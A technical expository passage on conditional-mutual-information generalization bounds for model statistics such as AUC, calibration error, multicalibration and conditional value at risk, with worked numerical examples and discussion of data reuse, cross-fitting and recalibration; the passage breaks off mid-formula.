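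Projection can be as simple as keeping one coordinate. The loss −⟨w, z⟩ is the average over all d coordinates of −(√d·wₖ)(√d·zₖ), so a coordinate chosen at random gives the right loss on average. For the ridge learner, √d·wₖ is the mean of n signs and lies between −1 and 1. Quantisation then replaces this mean with 1 or −1 at random, with probabilities that preserve its value on average. The expected gap is still 1/n, but the model is now a single binary number with a CMI of at most log 2 in total, which gives a bound of 0.24 in any dimension. If every sign is equally likely, the actual CMI is about 1/(4n), or 0.0025 nats, and the bound is 0.014.

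| Bound for the ridge learner, n = 100 and d = 6,400 | Value |
|---|---|
| ld-CMI scaled by the range | 2.35 |
| Any w in the unit ball, no information | 0.10 |
| ld-CMI scaled by stability | 0.024 |
| ld-CMI after adding noise to the losses | 0.014 |
| CMI of one rounded coordinate | 0.014 |
| ld-CMI scaled by the typical loss difference | 0.012 |
| Typical loss difference, no information | 0.010 |
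| True gap | 0.010 |

The projected model generalises like the original without revealing much about its training set. This is consistent with the results on accuracy, because a single random coordinate predicts badly and only the average over many of them recovers the accurate model. The calculation also relies on the loss being linear. With a curved loss, projection and rounding change the average loss, and a valid bound has to include that change. When the change is large, as with the noisy weights above, projection and rounding do not give a small bound.

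For some learners, any reliable bound computed from the training data will sometimes be far too high. Suppose a random parity rule on d binary inputs produced the labels, and the learner has d uniformly random examples. In 58% of training sets, exactly two rules fit the data. The learner has to pick one, and its population loss is 0 if it picks correctly and 0.5 if it doesn't. Nothing in the data distinguishes these cases, so a bound that holds more than half the time on such data must be at least 0.5, even when the learner's loss is 0. One more random example would identify the correct rule only half the time, because the two rules agree on half of all inputs.

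## Estimating a statistic of a model from its own training data

People often judge a model by a number other than its average loss. A hospital may want to know how often a disease score ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, how well predicted risks match actual frequencies, or the highest error rate in any patient group. Each of these is a statistic Φ of the model and a whole batch of examples, not an average of fixed per-example losses, so the usual CMI bounds do not apply directly. Φ is still likely to look better on the training data than on the whole population.

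### Two sources of error

Write Φ_train for the statistic on the n training examples, Φ_ghost for its value on the n ghost examples and Φ_pop for its value on the population. Then

Φ_pop − Φ_train = (Φ_pop − Φ_ghost) + (Φ_ghost − Φ_train).

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) treats the two differences separately. The model did not train on the ghost examples, so the first difference is the usual error from evaluating a fixed model on a fresh batch. The second difference compares two batches of the same size, only one of which the model trained on. CMI limits the second difference but does not affect the first.

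The first difference is zero on average when the statistic is an average loss, but other statistics can be biased even on fresh data. Suppose a fixed model has an error rate of 10% in each of 20 equally large groups, and the statistic is the highest error rate in any group. In a batch of 10,000, each group has 500 examples, so its measured error rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 measured rates averages about 12.5% on both the training batch and the ghost batch. The second difference is therefore zero on average, while the first averages about −2.5 points.

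The expected maximum of several sample averages is at least the maximum of their true means, so Φ_pop is at most the expected value of Φ_ghost. An upper bound on the second difference is therefore enough to bound the expected value of Φ_pop from above. For statistics that don't satisfy this inequality, the first difference needs its own bound, which depends on the statistic.

### Swapping the two batches

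Flipping one coin changes only one pair's contribution to the gap when the loss is an average, but when the statistic is the highest group error, it can also change which group is the worst. The worst group may also differ between the training batch and the ghost batch. Futami and Fujisawa treat the whole calculation, including the search for the worst group, as a single function of the coins. Requiring the error rates in the two batches to be close for every group at once would again be uniform convergence, and the bound would loosen as the number of groups grew.

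Fix the supersample and the model's predictions on it. For coins u, let Γ(u) be the statistic on the ghost batch minus the statistic on the training batch. Flipping every coin swaps the two batches, so Γ changes sign. With two pairs, for example, Γ(00) = −Γ(11) and Γ(01) = −Γ(10). Fair coins make all four outcomes equally likely, so these values cancel and the mean of Γ is zero. This holds for any statistic, provided the two batches have the same size.

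Now assume that Γ is sub-Gaussian with parameter L under fair coins. Let K be the KL divergence between the coins' actual distribution, given the predictions and the supersample, and fair coins. As in the proof for average losses, the Donsker-Varadhan bound with the best choice of t gives E[Γ] ≤ L√(2K). The average of K over predictions and supersamples is the f-CMI. Because the square root is concave, averaging both sides gives

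|E[Φ_ghost − Φ_train]| ≤ L · √(2·f-CMI).

The f-CMI depends on the learner and the data, and L depends on the statistic. A single limit on f-CMI therefore gives a bound for every statistic whose L we can find. If the learner ignores its data, the bound is zero, however many groups the statistic searches through. The bound on the expected absolute difference is L√(2(f-CMI + log 2)).

Steinke and Zakynthinou had already used the change of sign in 2020, in a CMI bound on the absolute gap. They compared the statistic's value on the training data with its expected value on a fresh batch of n examples. With this target, the bias of the first difference is zero by definition, but the target for the 20 groups is then 12.5% instead of the true 10%.

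### Sensitivity to one example

The simplest way to find L is to ask how much one example can change the statistic. Suppose that, for any fixed model, replacing one example in a batch changes Φ by at most β. Flipping one coin replaces one example in each of the two batches, so it changes Γ by at most 2β. The bounded-differences inequality, which extends Hoeffding's lemma to functions of several independent variables, then gives

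log E[exp(tΓ)] ≤ (t²/8) · n · (2β)² = t²nβ²/2.

So L is at most β√n. If the sensitivity differs between pairs, L² is at most the sum of their squared sensitivities. For an average loss between 0 and 1, β is 1/n and L is 1/√n, which reproduces the f-CMI bound √(2·f-CMI/n). With an f-CMI of 50 nats and n = 10,000, the bound for a statistic with β = 2/n is 0.2.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose exactly half of the population is ill, and a learner chooses between the rules "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy" by counting errors on 10,001 training examples. The chosen rule is right on more than half of them, so the median training loss is always 0. On the ghost examples, the median is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected difference is 0.5, although the learner's choice reveals at most 0.69 nats. The gap in average loss is only 0.004. The gap in the median is so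 large because changing one example can move the median from 0 to 1, which also makes β equal to 1 and the bound vacuous.

Futami and Fujisawa also derive a bound that uses one coin at a time. They turn the ghost batch into the training batch by swapping one pair after another, which splits the gap into n changes of size at most β. If change i has Iᵢ nats of mutual information with coin i, given the supersample, the expected gap is at most β Σ√(2Iᵢ). For an average loss, this reproduces the per-pair bound based on e-CMI. For other statistics, each change may depend on all the other coins, because they determine which examples are in the partly swapped batch. For the same reason, the proofs of fast rates for learners with low training error do not generally extend to these statistics.

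### Area under the ROC curve

Many diagnostic classifiers give each patient a score and predict "ill" if it is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more ill patients. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill patients detected against the share of healthy patients wrongly predicted to be ill, for every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a random ill patient has a higher score than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores. If 90% of people are healthy, a model that gives everyone the same low score, and so always predicts "healthy", has an accuracy of 90% but an AUC of 0.5.

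On a batch with n₊ ill and n₋ healthy patients, the AUC is the share of the n₊n₋ possible comparisons that the scores get right. Suppose first that a hospital recruits fixed numbers of ill and healthy patients, so that we can pair ill with ill and healthy with healthy. Each ill patient takes part in n₋ comparisons, so replacing one changes the AUC by at most 1/n₊. Replacing a healthy patient changes it by at most 1/n₋. Adding the squares gives L² = 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, and

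|expected gap in AUC| ≤ √( 2·f-CMI·(1/n₊ + 1/n₋) ).

For a fixed model, the AUC on fresh data is an unbiased estimate of the population AUC here, so the bound also limits the gap between the training AUC and the population AUC. With 10,000 patients and 50 nats of conditional mutual information, the bound is 0.20 if half the patients are ill. If only 100 are ill, the bound exceeds 1, because each ill patient affects 1% of the comparisons.

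Scores are usually continuous, so a deterministic learner's f-CMI is at its maximum. But the AUC depends only on the order of the 2n scores, so the proof also works if the information in that order replaces the f-CMI. If the score is a weighted sum of ten inputs, the order changes only when the weights pass a point where two examples tie. Counting the regions between these points limits the information in the order to at most 162 nats at n = 10,000, whatever the learner. With equally large classes, the bound is then 0.36, and it falls to 0.044 with a million patients.

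Steinke and Zakynthinou treat the harder case in which the number of positive examples is random. A batch might then contain a single positive example, and replacing it could change the AUC from 0 to 1. They therefore work with the number of correct comparisons, which changes by at most n − 1 when one example changes. If p is the share of positives in the population, this number is close to p(1 − p)n² times the AUC unless the batch has an unusual mix of classes. Their proof allows an error of ε/4 for the mix of classes in the training batch, ε/2 for the difference between the training and ghost batches, and ε/4 for the difference between the ghost batch and the population. Only the middle step uses CMI. The result is that the training AUC differs from the population AUC by more than ε with probability at most

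(48·CMI + 149) / (ε²p(1 − p)n).

If some fixed threshold always separates the training classes perfectly, a simpler argument works. The AUC is at least 1 minus the share of ill patients below the threshold and the share of healthy patients above it. These two shares add up to at most the error rate divided by the smaller of p and 1 − p. Inserting the bound for zero training loss gives

expected AUC ≥ 1 − 1.5·CMI / (n·min(p, 1 − p)).

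The table uses a CMI of 50 nats throughout. The second and third columns assume n = 10,000.

| Share of positives | Bound on the expected gap, fixed class sizes | Guaranteed expected AUC, no training errors | Examples needed for an error of at most 0.1 in 95% of runs, random class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.985 | 20 million |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.925 | 57 million |
| 1% | vacuous | 0.25 | 515 million |

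The last column is so large partly because Steinke and Zakynthinou did not try to find good constants. The dependence on p is roughly right, because the variance of a fixed model's AUC can be of order 1/(p(1 − p)n). An estimate from fresh data is therefore also less precise when positives are scarce. If a model assigns random scores to 10,000 people, its AUC has a standard deviation of 0.006 when half of them are ill and 0.029 when 100 are.

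### Using one data set repeatedly

Suppose an analyst trains 20 models separately on the same 10,000 records, with independent randomness and a CMI of at most 2.5 nats each. The CMI of separate analyses adds up at most, so the 20 models together have a CMI of at most 50 nats. The analyst then keeps the model with the lowest training loss. This choice uses the training data again, but it has only 20 possible outcomes, so it adds at most log 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. The total is at most 53 nats, and the expected gap of the chosen model is therefore at most 0.103.

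The sum can fail when a later analysis depends on an earlier result, as in the checksum example. On its own, the second algorithm in that example has low CMI because fair coins seldom produce a matching checksum. But once an observer knows the checksum, only about one selection in 1,000 is still possible, and the remaining coins are no longer fair.

Steinke and Zakynthinou propose fixing this with universal CMI, the largest mutual information between the output and the coins over all supersamples and all distributions of the coins, including biased and dependent ones. If the first algorithm has a universal CMI of at most b₁, and the second has at most b₂ for every fixed result it might receive, the combination has at most b₁ + b₂. The proof splits the total into what the first output reveals and what the second adds given the first. The second part is a mutual information under the coins'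 distribution given the first output, and b₂ bounds it because universal CMI covers every distribution. The two checksum algorithms together reveal 69.3 nats, of which the first reveals 6.9. The second has a universal CMI of 62.4 nats, and adding this to 6.9 gives the correct total.

Universal CMI is harder to limit than CMI, but arguments that count possible outputs still apply, because the count does not depend on how likely each selection is. A compression scheme that keeps 10 of 10,000 examples still has a universal CMI of at most 99 nats. For an ε-differentially private algorithm, however, the limit rises from ε²n/2 to εn. At ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, it rises from 50 to 1,000 nats, and the bound on the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.45.

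Steinke and Zakynthinou sketch an example in which privacy does little to limit universal CMI. They allow only selections that differ in many places, like the codewords of an error-correcting code. A private algorithm hides the effect of any one record, but its output can still reveal which of these very different training sets it received.

For private algorithms, we don't need universal CMI. Their CMI is limited by KL divergences of at most ε²/2, which add up across analyses even when each analysis depends on earlier results. Ten such analyses at ε = 0.1 have a combined CMI of at most 500 nats, which limits the gap to 0.32.

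Russo and Zou's 2016 bound covers adaptive analysis. If each estimate is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the bias is at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the final choice and the values of all the estimates, however many steps led to that choice. Russo and Zou compare two analysts. The first tests 2,000 genes against one fixed measure of weight change. The second plots the data, picks one of three periods, discards the half of the genes with low expression, and then reports the highest correlation.

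The second analyst could have reported any of 6,000 correlations, so the information is at most 8.7 nats, compared with 7.6 for the first. With 1,000 people, σ is about 0.032 if there is no true correlation, and the bound on the bias is 0.13 for the second analyst and 0.12 for the first. The true information may be much lower for both. If one gene has a far stronger correlation than the rest, the analysts would select it in almost any sample, so their choice depends very little on noise.

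Russo and Zou also recommend randomisation. Suppose the estimates are jointly Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the analyst sees each one only with independent noise of the same standard deviation added. Each noisy estimate then carries at most ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 nats of information. After the analyst has seen ten of them, the bias of the next estimate they select is at most 2.6σ, however many estimates there are to choose from.

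### Holding data out and cross-fitting

Holding data out avoids the need to measure information. If the learner trains on 8,000 of 10,000 records and the analyst computes the statistic once on the other 2,000, the model is independent of the test records. However, the learner loses a fifth of its data, and the smaller test batch makes the statistic noisier and sometimes more biased. For example, if the 2,000 records form 20 groups of 100, and the model's true error rate is 10% in every group, the highest measured group error averages about 16%.

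A held-out set also gives less protection when it is reused. If the analyst picks the best of 20 models by their error on the same 2,000 held-out records, the mutual information bound implies that the chosen model's measured error can be too low by up to 0.027 on average. Russo and Zou note that it is often unclear how to form a held-out set from a time series or a network, where the observations depend on one another. Their bound does not assume independent observations.

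Cross-fitting wastes less data. The analyst splits the records in two, trains a model on each half, evaluates each model on the other half, and combines the results. Every record contributes to the final estimate, but each model trains on only half the data. Splitting the records into more parts lets each model train on a larger share, but requires more models.

This method is common in treatment-effect estimation. Let Y be a patient's outcome, T the treatment and X the patient's characteristics, and suppose that Y = θT + f(X) + noise, where θ is the effect we want. The analyst trains one model q to predict Y from X and another, p, to predict T from X. The estimate of θ is then

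Σ (Yᵢ − q(Xᵢ))(Tᵢ − p(Xᵢ)) / Σ (Tᵢ − p(Xᵢ))².

Small errors in the two models barely affect this estimate, but overfitting can ruin it. If both models memorise their training records and the analyst evaluates the formula on those records, every difference is zero and the estimate is 0/0.

*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) explains, for a wider class of problems, that cross-fitting lets the analyst apply standard bounds as if the auxiliary models were fixed, and then add a term for their inaccuracy. Training and evaluating on the same data requires a further argument based on uniform convergence. Van der Laan obtains equally fast rates in that case, but only under conditions that limit the complexity of the class of auxiliary models.

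*Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* (Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern, 2022) replaces the limit on complexity with a stability condition. Changing one training record must change the terms of the formula by less than order 1/√n on average, whether they are evaluated at that record or at a new one. The auxiliary models' root-mean-square error must also shrink faster than n^(−1/4), as cross-fitting also requires. Under these conditions, the analyst can use all the records both to fit the auxiliary models and to estimate θ. The estimate still has the usual normal distribution in large samples, which gives confidence intervals.

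The proof replaces each record's term with the value it would have if the models had been trained without that record. Stability makes the total error from these replacements negligible and keeps the new terms nearly uncorrelated. Chen and colleagues construct an example with a sensitivity of exactly order 1/√n in which the step fails, so the stability condition cannot be weakened in general.

Bagging can meet the condition. It trains many models on random subsamples of m of the n records and averages their predictions. Each record appears in a fraction m/n of the subsamples, so changing it moves the average by about m/n, which is small enough if m grows more slowly than √n. This works even for models that predict by copying the outcome of the most similar stored record. With 10,000 records, m should be well below 100, and models trained on so few records may be too inaccurate to meet the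 other requirement.

This argument uses stability rather than CMI. A CMI bound could not easily replace it, because the error from overfitting must be much smaller than the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. For an average of bounded terms, L is also of order 1/√n, so the bound L√(2·f-CMI) is small enough only if the f-CMI tends to zero as n grows.

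## Estimating calibration error

A model's predicted risks are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so that 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% are ill. Let f(X) be the predicted risk and Y the diagnosis, which is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. The true calibration error (TCE) is

TCE = E| P(Y = 1 | f(X)) − f(X) |.

A calibrated model can still fail to distinguish between classes. If 30% of people are ill, a model that predicts a 30% chance of illness for everyone has a TCE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5.

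When predictions are continuous, hardly any two patients have the same predicted risk, so we can't measure how often illness occurs at each value. Analysts therefore sort the predictions into B bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of its patients who are ill. The average difference across bins, weighted by the number of patients in each, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Some papers use this name for the TCE, but *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) uses it only for the binned estimate. Here is an example with 1,000 patients and five bins.

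| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Share ill | Difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 500 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| ECE | | | | | 0.040 |

### Binning bias and finite-sample bias

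The second bin has a measured error of zero, but errors within it may cancel out. Suppose 100 of its patients have a predicted risk of 0.25 and 35 of them are ill, while the other 100 have a predicted risk of 0.35 and 25 of them are ill. Splitting the bin in two would raise the ECE from 0.04 to 0.06. For this reason, *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) calls binned estimates an unreliable proxy for the original classifier's error. Even with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, as *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows with the triangle inequality for a closely related measure.

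Chance has the opposite effect and tends to raise the ECE. In the third bin, the share of ill patients has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. Because the ECE adds up absolute differences, chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ECE on 10,000 patients averages about 0.014 with 20 bins and 0.044 with 200, although the TCE is 0.

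Let TCE_bin be the value that the ECE approaches as the amount of test data grows while the bins stay fixed. Then TCE_bin ≤ TCE because of binning, and TCE_bin ≤ E[ECE] because of chance variation in the test data. These inequalities don't determine whether the ECE is above or below the TCE, so the ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the TCE, even on average.

No method can estimate the TCE reliably without assumptions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes the same difficulty for the squared version of the error. Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, no two are the same, and the diagnoses look like fair coin flips. If every patient really has a 50% chance of illness, the TCE is 0.05. But the data would look the same if an irregular rule determined each diagnosis from the later decimal places of the prediction, and then the TCE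 would be about 0.5.

### Choosing the number of bins on fresh data

Futami and Fujisawa exclude such rules by assuming that the true frequency of illness changes by at most L times the change in the predicted risk. With B bins of equal width, binning then lowers the error by at most (1 + L)/B. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* makes a weaker assumption, which allows sudden jumps but limits how much the frequency can rise and fall in total. It still obtains an upper bound on the TCE from a finite sample.

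To bound the effect of chance, we can write the ECE as a sum over bins:

ECE = Σ_b | (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) · 1[f(Xᵢ) is in bin b] |.

Let g_b be the difference between the average inside the absolute value and its expected value. Since exp(t|g_b|) ≤ exp(tg_b) + exp(−tg_b), the exponential moment of Σ|g_b| is at most a sum over the 2ᴮ ways of giving each bin a plus or minus sign. For any fixed choice of signs, the total is an ordinary average of n terms between −1 and 1, because each patient falls into only one bin. Its exponential moment is at most exp(t²/(2n)), so

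E|ECE − TCE_bin| ≤ (B log 2)/t + t/(2n),

and the best t gives √(2B log 2/n).

Bounding each bin separately, as if all n patients could fall into it, gives B/√n instead. For 21 bins and 10,000 patients, this is 0.21, compared with 0.054 from the joint argument. On fresh data, we could also avoid the exponential moment by adding up the bins' standard deviations, taking into account each bin's share of the patients. This gives √(B/n), or 0.046. We need the joint exponential moment for training data because the Donsker-Varadhan bound requires one.

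The table shows the two terms for n = 10,000 and L = 1.

| Bins | Binning term, 2/B | Chance term, √(2B log 2/n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.026 | 0.43 |
| 21 | 0.095 | 0.054 | 0.15 |
| 49 | 0.041 | 0.082 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.18 |

The total is smallest when B grows like n^(1/3). It then shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Futami and Fujisawa point out that no method can estimate a whole function of this kind at a faster rate. But the TCE is a single number, so it could be somewhat easier to estimate. Their bound doesn't improve if the function is smoother, because replacing each prediction with its bin's average can already change the result by 1/B.

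Many analysts use bins with equal numbers of patients instead of equal widths. The boundaries then depend on the data, which adds 2B/(n − B) to the chance term and replaces n with n − B inside the square root. The rate is still n^(−1/3).

### Calibration error on the training data

The ECE on the training data may also be too low because the model has fitted those labels. For a fixed supersample and fixed predictions, let D_b be the sum of Y − f(X) over the ghost points in bin b minus the same sum over the training points in that bin, all divided by n. The ECEs of the two batches differ by at most Σ|D_b|.

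The sign argument works here too, with redrawn coins as the source of randomness. For fixed signs, each pair contributes the difference between two numbers in [−1, 1], so the difference can be as large as 2. The exponential moment is at most 2ᴮ·exp(2t²/n), and the Donsker-Varadhan bound gives

E|ECE_ghost − ECE_train| ≤ (e-CMI + B log 2)/t + 2t/n.

The best t turns the right-hand side into

√( 8(e-CMI + B log 2) / n ).

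Here e-CMI is the information about the coins contained jointly in the full table of values Y − f(X) and the bin of each example. With n = 10,000, B = 21 and an e-CMI of 50 nats, the bound is 0.23, compared with 0.11 if e-CMI were zero. Applying the usual bound for absolute gaps to each bin and adding up the results would count the 50 nats 21 times and give about 2.1, which is vacuous.

The theorem in the 2024 paper uses a smaller quantity, the information in the single number |ECE_ghost − ECE_train|. The resulting bound can't hold in general. Suppose everyone is ill, and a learner predicts 0.99 for the records it has stored and 0.01 for all others. The gap is 0.98 whatever the coins were, so it carries no information about them, and the formula gives a bound of 0.11 for 21 bins and 10,000 examples. The proof has to recalculate the gap for redrawn coins, which requires the full table. It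 therefore supports only the version with the table, which Futami and Fujisawa give in a remark and describe as looser.

Their 2026 method for batch statistics removes the bin term from this comparison. Replacing one example changes the ECE by at most 2/n, so swapping the two batches gives

|E[ECE_ghost − ECE_train]| ≤ √( 8·f-CMI / n )

for fixed bins, however many there are. Because TCE_bin is at most the average ECE on ghost data, it exceeds the average training ECE by at most the same amount. The bin term is still needed for a two-sided estimate, since even fresh data can give an ECE that is too high. With equal-count bins, the boundaries come from the training set and can reveal coins, so they have to be counted as part of the model's output.

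Futami and Fujisawa suggest in the 2024 paper that training sets may give better estimates of the TCE than test sets when the model generalises well, because training sets are usually larger. With L = 1 and the best number of bins, the bound for 1,000 test examples is 0.27. The corresponding bound for 10,000 training examples is 0.20 if the information is zero, and it stays below 0.27 only if the information is less than about 30 nats, or 0.003 nats per pair.

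### Recalibration with reused data

Analysts can correct a badly calibrated model by replacing each prediction with the share of ill patients in its bin. In the first table, every patient with a predicted risk above 0.8 would get a new prediction of 0.80. Analysts usually calculate these shares from a separate recalibration set, which leaves less data for training.

Reusing the training set avoids the need for a separate set but can fail completely. Suppose a network predicts 0.99 or 0.01 for every patient, is always right on its training data, and is right for 90% of new patients with either prediction. The shares of positive cases in the training data are 1 and 0 for the two predictions, so recalibration makes the predictions more extreme and leaves a calibration error of 0.1. A separate set would give shares close to 0.9 and 0.1.

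For recalibration on reused data with equal-count bins, Futami and Fujisawa bound the expected TCE of the new predictions by

2√( 2(f-CMI + B log 2) / n ).

The recalibrated model fits the training shares exactly, so any remaining error comes from differences between the training data and new data. The proof splits these into differences in the number of ill patients per bin and differences in the total number of patients per bin, each divided by n. It bounds the sum of each kind by √(2(f-CMI + B log 2)/n), and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

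This step underestimates how much one pair can matter when its two examples fall into different bins. If a learner puts all training examples in one bin and all ghost examples in another, the differences in the bins' shares of all patients add up to 2, but the formula for that sum gives only about 1.18, even at the largest possible f-CMI. We can repair the argument by keeping the two kinds of difference together. For each bin, the worst possible training share is 0 or 1, which together with the two signs makes four cases per bin instead of two. This gives the same bound with B log 4 in place of B log 2, again with the bin boundaries included in the information.

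Futami and Fujisawa tested recalibration on two tasks. A small convolutional network distinguished the MNIST digits 4 and 9, with n = 4,000, and a pretrained ResNet-50 classified CIFAR-10 photographs by whether they showed a dog, with n = 20,000. They trained each network both with a standard optimiser and with Langevin noise. The separate recalibration set had 100 examples.

| Task and training | Gap with 100 separate examples | Gap with reused data | Bound for separate examples | Bound for reused data |
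|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.0085 | 0.0058 | 0.8475 | 0.1444 |
| MNIST, Langevin | 0.0101 | 0.0072 | 0.8475 | 0.1444 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0139 | 0.0197 | 1.455 | 0.0865 |
| CIFAR-10, Langevin | 0.0109 | 0.0089 | 1.455 | 0.0865 |

Reusing the training data gave a smaller gap in three of the four settings. The gap was larger for CIFAR-10 with standard training, possibly because that network overfitted more, as in the example of the overconfident network. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On MNIST with standard training, for example, the two gaps differ by 0.0027, with standard deviations of 0.0016 and 0.0026. The CIFAR-10 results come from only two supersamples with five selections each.

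The bounds for reused data come from a version of the theorem that replaces f-CMI with the information in each of the two sums:

√( 2(I₁ + B log 2)/n ) + √( 2(I₂ + B log 2)/n ).

The number of bins was n^(1/3), rounded down, which is 15 for MNIST and 27 for CIFAR-10. If we set I₁ and I₂ to zero, the formula gives 0.1442 for MNIST and 0.0865 for CIFAR-10. The reported values are 0.1444 and 0.0865, so the estimated information was about 0.03 nats per term for MNIST and at most about 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Almost the entire bound therefore depends on n and B alone, which is why it is identical for both kinds of training, even though the CIFAR-10 gap with reused data is more than twice as large with standard training.

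These estimates are weak evidence that the networks revealed so little information. Futami and Fujisawa used a nearest-neighbour estimator with five or ten selections per supersample, which is far too few. Each sum is also a single number, so this version has the same problem as the theorem for the ECE. With zero information in the full table, the corrected bound would be 0.20 for MNIST and 0.12 for CIFAR-10, and any real information would raise it.

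The bounds also make reuse look better than it is compared with separate recalibration sets. Dividing 100 examples into 15 or 27 bins leaves between three and seven in each. With four bins, the bound for 100 separate examples would be 0.32 instead of 0.85 or 1.46.

### Smooth calibration error

Many of these difficulties come from the TCE itself, because tiny changes to the predictions can change it greatly. If half of all patients are ill and a model predicts 0.5 for everyone, its TCE is 0. If it instead predicts 0.501 for the ill patients and 0.499 for the healthy ones, its TCE is 0.499. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) propose judging calibration measures by how closely they follow the average distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. For the second set of predictions, that distance is at most 0.001.

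One measure that passes their test is the smooth calibration error,

smCE = max over h of E[ h(f(X))·(Y − f(X)) ],

where h takes values between −1 and 1 and changes by at most as much as the prediction does. A function h that changes slowly can't treat 0.499 and 0.501 very differently, so the smCE in the example is only 0.0005. It needs no bins and no assumption about L. On n fresh examples its error is of order 1/√n, compared with n^(−1/3) for the best binned estimate of the TCE.

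*Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) bounds the difference between the training and population smCE by the complexity of the model class. The swapping argument instead gives a bound that depends on the algorithm. Replacing one example changes the smCE by at most 2/n. Multicalibration, which checks calibration within many subgroups, includes smCE as a special case. Futami and Fujisawa's 2026 theorem implies that the expected difference between ghost and training smCE is at most 2√(2·f-CMI/n).

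For a deterministic learner with continuous predictions, f-CMI is still at its maximum, but rounding now helps because rounding every prediction to two decimals changes the smCE by at most 0.01. The ECE, by contrast, can jump when a prediction crosses a bin boundary. For logistic regression with ten inputs, the number of possible tables of rounded predictions limits the information to 144 nats at n = 10,000, whatever the training method. The bound on the expected gap, including 0.02 for rounding, is then 0.36, or 0.06 with a million examples.

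A small gap is useful only if the training error is small too. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, show when ordinary training achieves this. If the smCE is large, some gentle adjustment of the predictions would lower the squared loss. A learner that has nearly minimised the loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖² can't have missed a large improvement of this kind, so its training smCE is at most

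√( λ + optimisation error ).

For λ = 0.0001 and exact optimisation, this is 0.01. However, the class must contain the adjusted predictor, which is true for a Laplace kernel with one input, but not for a Laplace kernel with several inputs or for a Gaussian kernel. Other universal kernels still have a guarantee, but with a slower rate. A smaller λ also allows more complex models, which loosens the bound on new data.

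The smCE can also miss errors that matter for decisions. If the model in the earlier example predicts 0.499 for the ill patients and 0.501 for the healthy ones, its smCE is again about 0.0005. A doctor who treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5 would treat all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones. The TCE is harder to estimate, but its value of 0.501 reveals the problem here. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) uses a similar pair of predictors to show that a small smCE alone does not guarantee good decisions. The guarantee requires adding noise to the predictions before anyone acts on them, and comparing them with a noisy version of the recalibrated predictions.

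## Estimating subgroup, tail and worst-case performance

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong about some of the people it is used on. Three statistics can be used to measure such failures. Multicalibration error is the largest calibration error in any subgroup, conditional value at risk is the average of the worst losses, and distributionally robust loss is the loss under the most damaging reweighting of the data. The swapping argument for batch statistics applies to all three, so the expected difference between the ghost and training values is at most L√(2·f-CMI), where L depends on the statistic.

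### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration with an example from lending. A lender could predict the same low chance of repayment for everyone in a disadvantaged community. If this matches the community's average, the predictions are calibrated there but far too low for the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration therefore requires calibration within each of a large collection of possibly overlapping subgroups, such as all those that a small decision tree can pick out.

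Futami and Fujisawa measure violations by

MC = max over c and h of | E[ c(X)·h(f(X))·(Y − f(X)) ] |.

Here c(X) is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 otherwise, and h restricts the test to a range of predictions. For example, h could be 1 between 0.3 and 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the community makes up 10% of applicants. Half of its members repay 70% of the time and the other half 10%, but the lender predicts 40% for all of them. The average error is 0 for the whole community but 0.3 for the first half. Since that half makes up 5% of applicants, MC is at least 0.015.

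This weighting by size can hide a serious error in a small subgroup. Among 10,000 applicants, an error of 0.2 for 200 people counts as 0.004, while an error of 0.02 for 4,000 people counts as 0.008. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the worst error after dividing by the subgroup's share of the data. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) instead weights subgroups by their signal-to-noise ratio. If about 30% of applicants in both subgroups repay, the error is 6.2 standard deviations in the smaller subgroup and 2.8 in the larger, so the smaller one now counts as worse. Dividing by size also makes the statistic more sensitive to individual applicants, because one person can change an average over 200 people far more than an average over 10,000.

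### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss of the worst fraction 1 − α of examples. It equals

min over τ of { τ + E[(ℓ − τ)₊] / (1 − α) },

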